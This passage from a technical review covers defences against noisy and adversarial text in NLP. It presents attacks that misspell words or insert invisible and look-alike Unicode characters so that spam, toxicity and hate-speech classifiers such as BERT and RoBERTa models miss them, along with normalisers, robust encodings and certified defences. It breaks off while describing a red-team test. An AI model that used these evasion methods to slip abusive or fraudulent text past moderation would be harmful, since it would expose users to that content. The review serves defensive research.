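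| Version of NLLB | Clean input | Input with errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.34 | 77.60 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuned on clean speeches | 78.82 | 78.14 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned on speeches with errors | 78.81 | 78.80 | 0.01 |

Adapting the model to the speeches improved its translations but left it almost as sensitive to errors as before. Training on errors removed this sensitivity without worsening translations of clean input. This supports Michel's distinction, at least in the narrow case where the training and test errors were the same type. Wrong prepositions were harder to handle, with 0.29 of the original loss of 0.83 remaining.

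Issam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to spot the wrong word from the internal values of each encoder layer. In models fine-tuned on errors, the classifiers did well in the lower layers and worse in the deeper ones, where the values for the wrong word had moved very close to those for the right word. The encoder seems to detect the error and then correct it, so fine-tuning on errors builds a kind of corrector into the model. Unlike a separate corrector, it doesn't have to produce a written correction, which may be part of its advantage in translation.

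The gains from noise training and adaptation overlap when the domain itself is noisy. In *Reference Free Domain Adaptation for Translation of Noisy Questions*, Gain, Appicharla and colleagues (2023) translated customers' questions on the Indian shopping site Flipkart from English into Hindi. Noise training added 1.1 BLEU points, fine-tuning on the site's questions added 1.5, and the two together added 1.9, less than the sum. The gains from VARD and FEMA overlapped in the same way on Early Modern English.

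Most correctors would fail on some of these questions. For example, "It works in samsung a50s" needs only capitals to be a correct sentence, but the customer meant to ask whether the product works with that phone. Gain and colleagues used a grammar corrector only during training, to help judge candidate translations. The corrector sometimes made a question worse, even removing the question mark they had added, so they compared each candidate with both the original question and the corrected one and kept the better score.

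### The comparison on later translators

These translators are all much smaller than current language models, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison between a corrector and training on artificial errors. The closest is by Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, who compared correctors with fine-tuning on real Reddit posts. One corrector was JamSpell, a fast spell checker that uses sequences of three words. The other was mT5, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to correct spelling. These are the COMET scores for MTNT posts translated from English to French:

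| Translator | Posts unchanged | After JamSpell | After mT5 | Best version of each sentence | Fine-tuned on posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.51 | 76.42 | 76.41 | 78.65 | 79.37 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 78.09 | 77.88 | 80.11 | 80.85 |
| Tower | 80.65 | 79.17 | 79.34 | 81.59 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 79.68 | 80.16 | 82.16 | not tested |

Both correctors made every translation model worse by at least a point. Correcting with mT5 improved 29.2% of the translations by Tower, a language model adapted for translation, and harmed 34.5%. Choosing the best version of each sentence would have turned the loss into a gain of about one point, but doing so requires knowing the right translation. Fine-tuning produced a larger gain where Peters and Martins could use it. But it also taught the models the style and vocabulary of Reddit, so its gain does not measure the effect of training on errors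 alone.

The correctors were useful when misspellings were the main problem. Peters and Martins added misspellings to clean sentences, and when at least half the words contained an error, correction with mT5 raised the score of OPUS, a small conventional translator, by more than 40 points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5's score fell slightly. They estimate that swapping two letters in every word would lower GPT-3.5's score by only about 4 points, compared with 71 for OPUS, so correction had little to recover. None of the open models had special training for robustness. Size and the number of languages do not fully explain the difference either, because M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as OPUS.

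Peters and Martins could not measure how much perfect correction would have helped on real posts because, they write, they know of no corpus with noisy sentences, hand-corrected versions and reference translations. The Reverso sentences that Náplava and colleagues released in 2021 have all three, so anyone could take a current model and repeat the test that found the 7.6-point gain.

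## Spelling correction against deliberate misspellings

Spammers deliberately misspell words so that a filter misses them but a person can still read them, whereas most of the tests so far used errors that were not chosen to make a program fail. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, altered the words most typical of spam in a set of test emails, and a simple filter's accuracy fell from 98% to 72%. They also cite a test of Perspective, Google's detector of abusive comments, in which misspelling a single insult lowered a sentence's toxicity score from 86% to 8%.

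Deliberate misspellings, which researchers call adversarial noise, require more of a normaliser than accidental ones. A normaliser that restores most of the affected words is useful against accidental errors, but an attacker can try one misspelling after another until one works. Suppose a sentence has 100 possible misspelled versions and a classifier labels 99 of them correctly. Its accuracy on this sentence is 99% if accidental errors produce each version equally often, but zero against an attacker who can test every version.

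The relevant measure is therefore worst-case accuracy:

worst-case accuracy = E [ min over x′ in B(x) of 1(f(x′) = y) ]

B(x) is the set of versions of x the attacker may use, and 1(…) equals 1 if the prediction matches the correct label y and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only if the model is right on every version. E averages over sentences. With a normaliser g in front of the model, f(x′) becomes f(g(x′)), so the attacker can also succeed by finding a misspelling that g handles badly.

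### A word recogniser in front of BERT

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested BERT on classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. A program simulating an attacker could insert, delete, replace or swap letters inside a word, but could not change the first or last letter, short words or common function words. It tried the permitted edits on each review until BERT's answer changed.

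One edit per review lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, which is worse than guessing, and two edits lowered it to 24.6%. In the *Adv-BERT* test, one randomly placed typing error per sentence had lowered BERT's accuracy by only about 7 points. Pruthi and colleagues checked 50 of the altered reviews that the classifier got wrong, and 48 still expressed the original opinion to a human reader.

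A single edit lowered a word-based classifier's score by 21 points and a character-based classifier's by 38. A word-based model treats most misspellings of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, so the attacker has few distinct inputs to try. A character model or a subword model such as BERT receives a different input for each misspelling, and one of them may produce the wrong answer. Reading smaller units can help with accidental errors, but here it gave the attacker more inputs to choose from.

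The defence was a small neural network that recognises the intended words before BERT receives them. It represents each word in three parts: the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. This "semi-character" representation, introduced by Sakaguchi and colleagues, draws on psychological studies of how people read words with jumbled middles. It treats "tomorrow" and two misspellings as follows:

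| Form | First letter | Middle letters, in any order | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | t | m, o, o, o, r, r | w |
| tomrorow | t | m, o, o, o, r, r | w |
| tomorow | t | m, o, o, o, r | w |

Swapping two middle letters doesn't change a word's representation, and dropping one changes only a single letter count. But "form" and "from" also have the same representation, so the recogniser has to use the surrounding words to distinguish them. It processes the sentence in both directions and chooses each output word from a list of 10,000. Training it requires only ordinary reviews with artificial misspellings, not sentiment labels.

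Rare words are a problem, because the list does not contain them. When the recogniser's output is "unknown", it needs a back-off, and Pruthi and colleagues compared three:

- Pass-through leaves the word as typed.
- The neutral back-off replaces it with "a", a word about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background back-off uses a second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of reviews, with a list of 78,000 words.

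### Against adversarial training and a spell checker

They also tried two ways of changing BERT. Noise training used random misspellings, while adversarial training repeatedly searched for misspellings that fooled the current model and trained it on those. The last comparison was with After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker that uses context.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
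|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Noise training | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Noise training, which had worked well for translation, did not help here, and adversarial training raised accuracy by barely a point against one-edit attacks. Both models fitted their misspelled training reviews but failed on attacks that used misspellings absent from those reviews. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that a word recogniser learns more from the same text because it is trained with a correct answer for every word, whereas the classifier has only one label per review.

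The comparison with the spell checker somewhat favours the recogniser, because Pruthi and colleagues trained it on movie reviews with the same four kinds of edit that the attacker used, while After the Deadline is a general tool. After the Deadline still did slightly better when the attacker replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard (80.0% against 78.8% for the neutral back-off). Against swaps, the neutral back-off lost no accuracy, as the representation would suggest.

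Whether the defence improves overall accuracy depends on what share of inputs are attacks. The neutral version lowers accuracy by 2.0 points on ordinary reviews and raises it by 29.2 points on reviews with one chosen edit, so it improves overall accuracy when more than about 6% of reviews are attacks. Pass-through lowers accuracy on ordinary reviews by only 0.5 points, and its threshold is about 2%.

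The loss of accuracy on clean text also depends on the task. When BERT had to judge whether 200 pairs of sentences were paraphrases, the neutral back-off lowered its accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced correctly spelled names. A film review usually expresses the same opinion without the director's name, but two sentences about different people are not paraphrases. Pass-through kept the names and did not lower accuracy on clean text. Its accuracy was also higher than the neutral back-off's against one edit, at 84.5% compared with 82.5%, and only one point lower against two edits.

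### Why the more accurate corrector can be less robust

The neutral back-off restores fewer words than the background one, yet it protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the recogniser's sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can obtain by misspelling a word, as a share of the misspellings tried:

sensitivity = E [ u / n ]

Here n is the number of misspellings, u is the number of distinct inputs the classifier receives after correction, and E is the average over sentences.

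An invented case shows how accuracy and sensitivity can conflict. Suppose an attacker can misspell "delightful" in ten ways in the review "a delightful and moving film", and two correctors handle them differently:

| | Corrector A | Corrector B |
|---|---|---|
| Restored to "delightful" | 8 | 6 |
| Not restored | 2, left as typed | 4, replaced by "a" |
| Distinct outputs | 3 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 20% |

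A is more accurate, but it lets two odd strings through, and the attack succeeds if the classifier treats either of them as negative. With B, the attacker can only delete the word, and "moving" may be enough to keep the classifier's answer positive.

The real recognisers followed this pattern:

| Back-off | Words wrong | Sensitivity with BERT | BERT's accuracy, one edit | Sensitivity with word-based model | Word-based model's accuracy, one edit |
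|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |
| Background | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% | 13.1% | 59.6% |
| Neutral | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |

The effect is clearest with the word-based model. The background recogniser made about a third fewer errors than the others but gave the least protection, only one point more than no defence (58.6%). Pass-through and the neutral back-off tied because a word-based classifier treats all unknown strings the same.

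Low sensitivity alone does not make a corrector useful. A corrector that replaced every word with "a" would have low sensitivity, but it would be as useless as an encoding that gave every sentence the same code.

### One code for words that share a misspelling

Jones and colleagues made the attacker much stronger. Pruthi's attacker could edit one or two words per sentence, while theirs could make one edit in every word, again leaving the first and last letters in place. This gives the sentence "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible versions, and an average movie review about 10⁹⁷. Across six classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, the accuracy of BERT with Pruthi's recogniser and the neutral back-off fell from 78.2% to 35.3%.

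These figures also come from a limited search for misspellings, so a better search might have lowered the accuracy further. Robust encodings avoid this uncertainty by giving easily confused words the same code, so most misspellings don't change the classifier's input.

The method starts from the 100,000 most frequent English words it can use and links any two that share a possible misspelling. For example, "at" and "abet" share "aet", and "abet" and "about" share "abot". The simplest version gives the same code to all words connected by a chain of these links, so "at" and "about" get the same code even though they share no misspelling. A misspelled word gets the code of the most frequent word it could stand for, and a string that resembles no listed word gets a special "unknown" code.

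This version is very stable but merges many words unnecessarily. A second version balances the two aims, stability and fidelity, by maximising

γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability

stability = −Σ ρ(w) · k(w)

fidelity = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

The sums run over all words w, and ρ(w) is w's frequency as a share of the total. k(w) is the number of different codes an attacker can produce by misspelling w, so stability is highest when every word leads to only one code. v(w) is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position reserved for w, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these lists for all words that share w's code.

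The fidelity term penalises merging a rare word with a common one only lightly. In a vocabulary of two words, the penalty for giving both the same code is 0.5 if they are equally common, but 0.18 if one makes up 90% of the text. The classifier will mostly treat the shared code as the common word, which is usually right. The algorithm starts with a separate code for every word and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most improves the total, until no merger improves it. In the example, it can give "at" and "about" different codes, but misspellings of the rare word "abet" can then lead to more than one code.

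### Computing the worst case exactly

Each word is encoded independently, so the possible encodings of a sentence are the combinations of its words' possible codes. If three words of "the movie was miserable" had one possible code each and the fourth had two, all 431,842,320 versions of the sentence would reduce to two encodings. Running the classifier on both would show whether any permitted misspelling could change its prediction.

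With the balanced version, 66% of movie reviews had only one possible encoding, compared with 25% in RTE, a GLUE task that involves judging whether one text implies another. Jones and colleagues counted a sentence as a failure if it had more than 10,000 encodings, which happened in 0.009% of cases. This shortcut doesn't work for a corrector that uses context, because an edit to one word can change the output for another, and the combinations multiply again.

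| System | No attack | Limited search for misspellings | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| BERT with noise training | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| BERT with Pruthi's recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
| BERT with linked-word codes | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced codes | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The guarantee covers one inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letter in each word. It excludes a second edit to the same word, changes to a word's first or last letter, letters from other alphabets, synonyms and added sentences. It was computed on a test set, where 71.3% of the sentences keep their correct label under every permitted misspelling. The classifier mislabels some of the remaining sentences without any attack, and permitted misspellings can make it mislabel the others.

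The protection lowers the score on ordinary text by 10.1 points. If every attacked input faces a persistent attacker, the balanced codes beat unprotected BERT once about 14% of inputs are attacked. Pruthi's recogniser is never the best of the three on these figures. It does worse than unprotected BERT until about 22% of inputs are attacked, and by then the codes are well ahead of both. This ranking does not carry over to the weaker attacker in Pruthi's own test, against whom the recogniser gave protection with little loss on ordinary text.

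The loss was only 3.9 points on MRPC, the paraphrase task that the neutral back-off had harmed, but 15.5 points on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When different words share a code, a small but decisive difference between two sentences can disappear.

Jones and colleagues also considered an attacker who can reorder the middle letters of every word. They used the semi-character representation directly as a code, made of a word's first letter, its middle letters in alphabetical order and its last letter. Such an attack never changes this code, so worst-case accuracy equalled ordinary accuracy, at 81.4%. Even a limited search for attacks reduced unprotected BERT's accuracy to 15.7%. However, the code merges words such as "form" and "from", which lowered accuracy by 4.8 points.

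The codes do not suit an unchanged task model. To use what BERT had already learned, Jones and colleagues represented each group by its most frequent word, but they still had to fine-tune BERT on the result. In an example from *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023), the quiz-show presenter Alex Trebek, recovering from a "minor heart attack in Los Angeles", becomes "alex think" with a "mother heart attack in less angeles".

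### What context adds

Robust encodings ignore context, but Gong and colleagues use it to decide, for example, whether "stupd" stands for "stupid" or "stud". Their corrector lists the dictionary words closest in spelling and picks the one whose embedding best fits those of the surrounding words, giving nearer words more weight. It correctly restored 84.0% of the altered words in abusive comments, compared with 71.3% for Ekphrasis, a tool for social media text, and 47.6% for PyEnchant, a general spell checker. Gong and colleagues chose which words to misspell but picked the edits at random, so they did not test misspellings chosen to defeat the corrector.

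*NeuSpell* (Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig, 2020) later compared ten spelling correctors on nearly 70,000 real spelling mistakes by learners of English. The spell checker Aspell, which considers each word alone, corrected 48.7%. The semi-character recogniser corrected 76.7%, and 79.8% when it also used context representations from ELMo. On 322 sentences with an ambiguous error, such as "whitch" for "which" or "witch", adding ELMo raised the recogniser's score from 65.9% to 69.7%. A corrector based on BERT scored 72.1%, slightly more than the commercial service Grammarly.

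Against deliberate misspellings, the improvement was less consistent. Jayanthi and colleagues repeated Pruthi's test with the three smaller classifiers:

| Classifier | Attack | Pruthi's recogniser, pass-through | With ELMo | Pruthi's recogniser, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | One edit | 63.2% | 64.0% | 63.2% |
| Word-based | Two edits | 52.4% | 58.0% | 54.0% |
| Character-based | One edit | 51.6% | 51.5% | 55.2% |
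| Character-based | Two edits | 39.8% | 41.0% | 48.4% |
| Both combined | One edit | 61.5% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| Both combined | Two edits | 56.5% | 54.5% | 55.5% |

Adding ELMo changed the results by between −2.0 and +5.6 points. The new corrector was compared only with pass-through. The last column, from the earlier experiments, shows that using the word "a" defended the character-based classifier better than using context from a language model. That classifier is the most exposed to unusual strings, so it could benefit most from lower sensitivity.

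### Short context and few candidates

FiRo, a corrector whose name combines fidelity and robustness, limits both the context and the choice of output. It represents each word in the semi-character way and then mixes in the words on either side:

cᵢ = α·hᵢ + ½(1 − α)·(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ₊₁)

where hᵢ is the representation of word i, cᵢ is the same word in context, and α is a weight set in training. A misspelling can therefore affect the correction of its immediate neighbours but no other words. When Nguyen and Chen replaced this average with self-attention, the mechanism by which models such as BERT weigh other words in a sentence, the system became less robust.

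FiRo then chooses among the words in its list that are within one edit of the typed word. There are always fewer than 100 of these, so an attacker has few possible outputs to aim for. Because the full list has 100,000 words, ten times as many as Pruthi's recogniser, most rare words and names survive.

To measure the balance, Nguyen and Chen added random errors to GLUE sentences and corrected them. Fidelity is the share of output words that match the clean text, and robustness is higher the fewer distinct outputs the different versions of a sentence produce:

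| System | Fidelity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust encodings | 0.678 | 0.931 |
| Pruthi's recogniser, rare words marked "unknown" | 0.863 | 0.811 |
| FiRo | 0.910 | 0.962 |

FiRo scores best on both, but the errors were random rather than chosen by an attacker. Nguyen and Chen therefore tested two kinds of attacker. The first found misspellings that fooled an unprotected BERT and sent them to the protected system. Against this attacker, FiRo gave higher average accuracy than robust encodings at every level tested, up to seven changed words. The second could query the protected system itself without limit. Against this attacker, FiRo was ahead only up to five changed words, or up to three if BERT had been fine-tuned on each system's output, and robust encodings did better beyond that. Testing a defence only against attackers who cannot query it can therefore overstate its robustness.

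FiRo has no robustness guarantee, but it works as a true normaliser. BERT performed almost as well on FiRo's output after training on ordinary text as it did after training on FiRo's output. FiRo also outperformed the other correctors at named entity recognition on CoNLL 2003, a task for which robust encodings discard too much information.

On real typing errors from GitHub, a code-sharing site, FiRo had a precision of 0.514 and a recall of 0.463, or about 46 correct changes and 44 wrong ones for every 100 errors. The recogniser that marks rare words "unknown" made about 29 correct changes and more than 350 wrong ones per 100 errors, presumably because technical writing contains many words outside its list. A low-sensitivity corrector that is harmless on film reviews can therefore introduce many errors into other kinds of text.

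### Later attacks and guarantees

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) found that word recognisers and robust encodings work only when the attacker stays within the limits their designers assumed, and it favours adversarial training instead. Adversarial training doesn't need a fixed list of permitted edits, but it offers no guarantee against an attacker with a better search method, and it helped BERT little in Pruthi's test.

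Another response is to guarantee robustness to more kinds of edit. *CERT-ED* (2024) derives a guarantee for all texts within a given Levenshtein distance (edit distance) of the input, with edits allowed anywhere in the text. Its classifier combines predictions over many randomly altered copies of the input. The proof shows that substitutions are the worst case, so only they need to be checked.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead train a classifier so that a single edit can change its scores only by a limited amount. If the leading label is far enough ahead, no single edit can overturn it, and one run of the classifier is enough to check this. On AG-News, a collection of news items on four equally common topics, they could guarantee correct answers for 38.80% of items against one edit and 13.93% against two. A program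 that always gave the same answer would be right 25% of the time under any number of edits. The guaranteed figures are lower bounds, so the true worst-case accuracy may be higher, but they show how much harder the problem becomes without the restrictions that robust encodings rely on.

In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) report a lack of new defences since large language models appeared, and suspect the cost of experiments is the reason. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, but used random errors rather than deliberate ones. They swapped letters in 10% of the words in reading and mathematics questions and built a corrector for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The corrector detected misspelled words fairly well (F1 of 0.77 to 0.81) and restored 67%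 to 70% of them, but accuracy did not rise significantly for any model on either task, and in one case it fell.

Zhu and colleagues blame confident wrong corrections, which they say do more harm than the misspellings they replace. The neutral back-off avoids guessing at unknown words, but losing a word matters more in a mathematics question than in a film review. Numbers are harder still, because swapping two digits produces another valid number. No corrector can detect that error from the spelling, and often a human reader couldn't either.

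Spelling correction is still used against fraud. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) correct words by up to two edits and split run-together words before a classifier checks each email for phishing. They report 94.26% accuracy on emails from later years than the training data, where labelling every email legitimate would have scored 83.3%. However, the classifier may have learned partly to recognise Enron's emails, because all the legitimate emails came from that company between 1997 and 2002, and the phishing emails were from 2005 or later.

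Kulal and colleagues note that poor spelling used to give phishing emails away. Correcting it reveals disguised words but also removes that clue. The loss matters less now that fraudsters can use language models to write faultless emails. A detector could keep the clue by counting the corrections and giving the classifier that number as a separate feature, though this would require retraining the classifier.

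## Unicode and encoding repair in front of hate-speech classifiers

Unlike misspellings, some alterations to a text are nearly or completely invisible to a reader, because different stored characters can look alike on a screen. A classifier receives the stored characters, so a sentence that anyone can read may reach it as a string of rare symbols. Keyboards and software introduce many of these differences by accident, but some people introduce them deliberately to get abusive posts past a moderation system.

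Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all the world's writing systems, gives every character a number. Text can differ from its usual form in several ways, and Unicode's own standard forms, NFC and NFKC, remove only some of the differences:

| Kind of difference | Example | Removed by NFC | Removed by NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed and decomposed accents | "é" as one character, or as "e" plus a separate accent | Yes | Yes |
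| Compatibility forms | "ﬁ" as one character, or as "f" plus "i" | No | Yes |
| Look-alike letters | Latin "B" and Cyrillic "В" | No | No |
| Invisible characters | Zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen | No | No |
| Wrongly decoded text | "sÃ³" for "só" | No | No |

### What NFC and NFKC change

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) describes how software produces NFC. The software first splits every composed character into a base letter and its marks, then sorts the marks into a fixed order, and finally rejoins letters and marks wherever a single character exists for the combination. If a keyboard produces "café" as five characters, with the accent last, NFC turns it into the usual four. Sorting matters for letters with several marks. A "q" with one dot above and one below looks the same whichever dot is stored first, and NFC converts both orders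 to the same one.

NFC only merges canonically equivalent characters, which should always look and behave the same, so it removes almost nothing that a task could need. NFKC also merges compatible characters, such as circled and plain digits, wide and narrow Japanese letters, or "ﬁne" with a ligature and "fine" without one. This is why it protected one of the models trained by Altıntaş and colleagues from most of the harm that decorative characters did to the others.

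Compatible characters can differ in meaning, though. NFKC changes "10³" to "103" and "2¼" to "21/4". It also merges the letter styles that mathematicians use to distinguish symbols. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to changing capitals to lower case, which is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. Losing superscripts matters more for a model that answers physics questions than for a hate-speech classifier, which rarely needs them.

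The choice also affects how closely the input matches the training data. The W3C, the web's standards body, recommends NFC for all content, and much text is already in that form. Training data drawn from web pages probably contains "10³" many times, so NFKC may move ordinary input further from that data, while NFC brings unusual input closer. This does not apply if the model's training text was also normalised with NFKC.

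Neither form changes text that consists only of ASCII characters (the unaccented letters, digits and symbols on an English keyboard). For such text, q in the break-even rule is zero, so the forms can do no harm.

Both forms leave look-alike letters unchanged because they are different letters. The Cyrillic "В" stands for the sound "v", and replacing it with a Latin "B" would corrupt every Russian word that contains it. Both forms also keep zero-width characters, some of which control whether neighbouring letters join in Persian or join the parts of some emoji. Removing them is safe in most English text but would damage text in other languages.

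### Repairing wrongly decoded text

Wrongly decoded text needs a different remedy, because all its characters are valid and only their combination is wrong. ftfy (short for "fixes text for you") is a Python library by Robyn Speer that repairs such text with hand-written rules. One example in ftfy's *Fixing problems and getting explanations* is the Portuguese word "só" ("only"). The table shows its bytes as pairs of hexadecimal digits:

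| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The original word | só |
| A program stores it as UTF-8 | 73 C3 B3 |
| Another program wrongly reads the bytes as Latin-1 | sÃ³ |
| ftfy converts the text back to bytes as Latin-1 | 73 C3 B3 |
| ftfy reads the bytes as UTF-8 | só |

Latin-1 is an older encoding that uses one byte per character. When UTF-8 text is misread as Latin-1, as with "cafÃ©" in the report's first example, no bytes are lost, so ftfy can recover the original bytes and decode them as UTF-8.

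ftfy does not know in advance which mistake a program made, or whether there was one. ftfy first returns the text unchanged if it is pure ASCII or contains no suspicious combinations of characters. Otherwise it tries a list of one-byte encodings in turn and accepts the first that yields valid UTF-8. This test is quite strict. In UTF-8 the byte C3 announces a two-byte character, and only 64 of the 256 possible bytes may follow it. Ordinary accented text seldom meets such conditions by chance.

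Correctly decoded text can look like an encoding error by coincidence. The French "IL Y MARQUÉ…" ends in an accented capital and an ellipsis, whose two bytes in one common encoding also form a valid UTF-8 character, "Ʌ". A program that checked only for valid UTF-8 would change the ending to "MARQUɅ". ftfy leaves the phrase alone because it already makes sense, in keeping with its stated aim of never changing correctly decoded text. VARD takes the same precaution against over-normalisation when it skips words on its list of modern spellings.

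Errors can also accumulate as text passes through several programs. To recover the name López from one shipping label, ftfy had to undo three rounds of HTML codes (which web pages use for special characters) and then one decoding error. The result was "LóPEZ", with a lowercase "ó", because the label's printer had capitalised everything while the accented letter was still in code. By default, ftfy repeats its whole series of repairs until the text stops changing.

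Some encoding errors destroy information. In wrongly decoded text, the second byte of "à" appears as a non-breaking space, which other software often replaces with an ordinary space. ftfy can restore the byte in "voilà le travail", but according to its documentation, this repair could sometimes change a correct space. If a program has replaced part of a character with a question mark, ftfy can only mark the place as unreadable.

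The order of the repairs matters too. Applying NFKC to "sÃ³" first would turn the superscript into an ordinary digit, giving "sÃ3". Its bytes would no longer be valid UTF-8, so the repair in the table would fail. ftfy avoids this by repairing the encoding before it applies a Unicode normalisation form. It uses NFC by default and replaces ligatures and full-width letters with separate rules, which provides some of the benefits of NFKC without losing superscripts.

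NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data, also includes ftfy as an optional step. According to NVIDIA's *modifiers.unicode_reformatter*, the toolkit's default settings repair encoding errors but leave ligatures, curly quotation marks and Unicode forms as they are. Training text cleaned this way will contain few encoding errors but plenty of curly quotation marks. When running ftfy in front of a model trained on such text, it is therefore better to use the toolkit's settings than ftfy's own defaults, which straighten the quotation marks.

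### The Adversarial Text Normalizer

The most detailed test of this kind of repair on hate speech is by Bitton and colleagues, who worked with colleagues at Meta. Their Adversarial Text Normalizer handles three classes of alteration:

- For characters inserted into words, it counts the punctuation marks inside each word, removes them if there are too many, and joins up the letters. It skips web addresses.
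- For letters replaced by similar-looking characters, it uses tables that give the plain letter for each substitute. These cover many look-alikes from other alphabets, which NFKC would leave in place.
- For abusive words that the writer has partly censored, it uses a list of such words and the patterns in which people usually hide them.

The normaliser has no learned parts, unlike the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues. It processes about 77 texts a second on one server processor, or 6.7 million a day. Bitton and colleagues used only simple string operations because they judged that anything requiring knowledge of words would take too much computation. An engineer can handle a new alteration by writing and testing one more function, whereas retraining a classifier means collecting or generating altered examples, then training and deploying the new version.

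The task models were five hate-speech classifiers based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with 125 million parameters each. They came from the project *Learning from the Worst*, in which, over several rounds, people wrote texts to fool a classifier and researchers retrained it on those texts. Bitton and colleagues altered the project's 4,120 test texts with AugLy, an open-source program that imitates alterations common on social media. The target share of words to alter could range from 30% to 100%.

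These are the scores, out of 100, for the classifier trained on all rounds:

| Alteration | Altered text | After normalisation | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.27 | 80.27 | – |
| Invisible characters | 46.87 | 80.38 | 100% |
| Decorative fonts | 50.43 | 78.91 | 95% |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 59.34 | 79.08 | 94% |
| Inserted punctuation | 50.74 | 56.43 | 19% |
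| Inserted spaces | 45.84 | 52.05 | 18% |
| Look-alike keyboard symbols | 56.17 | 56.19 | 0% |
| Typing errors | 61.81 | 61.74 | 0% |

The results depend on whether the altered characters have a normal use in English. Zero-width characters and decorative letters have almost none, so a rule can remove or replace every one of them. Punctuation and spaces occur in every sentence, so the normaliser has to infer which ones the writer meant. In one example, it returns "This, is augmented,text" for "This is augmented text". One of the other classifiers lost 1.27 points when the normaliser was applied to text with inserted spaces, perhaps because it left some of them in place.

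The normaliser has no rule for typing errors and leaves them unchanged. Bitton and colleagues included them to check that it does no further damage to text it cannot repair. They list keyboard symbols that stand in for letters among the alterations it covers when they describe the method, but count them as uncovered when they discuss the results. The scores support the second account.

Normalising the clean test set raised the five classifiers' scores by 0 to 0.25 points, whereas most of the spelling defences tested on film reviews lowered scores on unaltered text by 0.5 to 2 points. The share of altered texts at which normalising breaks even is therefore practically zero here.

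Normalising clean text lowered scores slightly more on a second task, natural language inference, where a model judges whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves the question open. On the last of three test sets, it lowered the scores of five models by an average of 0.4 points. Normalising text with invisible characters raised scores by an average of 9.0 points, so normalising every input would improve the overall score once more than about 4% of inputs contained these characters.

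### Normalisation and retraining together

All five hate-speech classifiers had learned from texts written to fool them, yet invisible characters still lowered their scores to between 35 and 51. The extra rounds of training had greatly improved the classifiers on clean text, from 57.79 after the first round to 80.27 with all rounds. Most of that improvement disappeared when the text contained invisible characters, and the normaliser brought it back:

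| Text with invisible characters | Classifier from round 1 | Classifier from all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Not normalised | 35.04 | 46.87 |
| Normalised | 58.37 | 80.38 |

More training alone added 11.8 points and the normaliser alone added 23.3, but together they added 45.3, more than the sum of 35.1. On Early Modern English, VARD and FEMA together gained less than the sum of their separate gains because they fixed many of the same errors. Here the two methods solve different problems. Training on difficult texts teaches the classifier to recognise indirectly expressed hatred, but this helps only if the words reach the classifier in a familiar form.

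Bitton and colleagues similarly recommend retraining against changes of meaning, such as rephrasing, and normalisation against changes of characters, and they advise using both. Recommending retraining for rephrased text seems safe, since no table of characters can undo a paraphrase. The case for normalisation has less support than it may appear to, because they did not retrain any classifier on text with invisible characters or decorative fonts. Their experiment therefore cannot show that noise training would have failed against these, though it does show that robustness to one kind of difficult text does not carry over to another.

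A normaliser also cannot make a classifier better than it was on clean text. On HateCheck, a separate set of 2,563 test sentences, invisible characters lowered the all-rounds classifier's score from 49.45 to 0.58. The normaliser restored it to 49.47, which is still a poor score.

### The test with skilled human adversaries

AugLy's alterations were random, and a determined person might choose different ones. One of the normaliser's developers had also helped develop AugLy. Bitton and colleagues appeal to a principle from computer security that a defence should face adaptive adversaries, who adjust their methods to what the defender does. They therefore asked members of a red team, security specialists who attack their own organisation's systems, to write altered hate speech. In the first half of the session, the specialists used what they already knew. In the second half, they could read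 the normaliser's code, and their task was to get past it.

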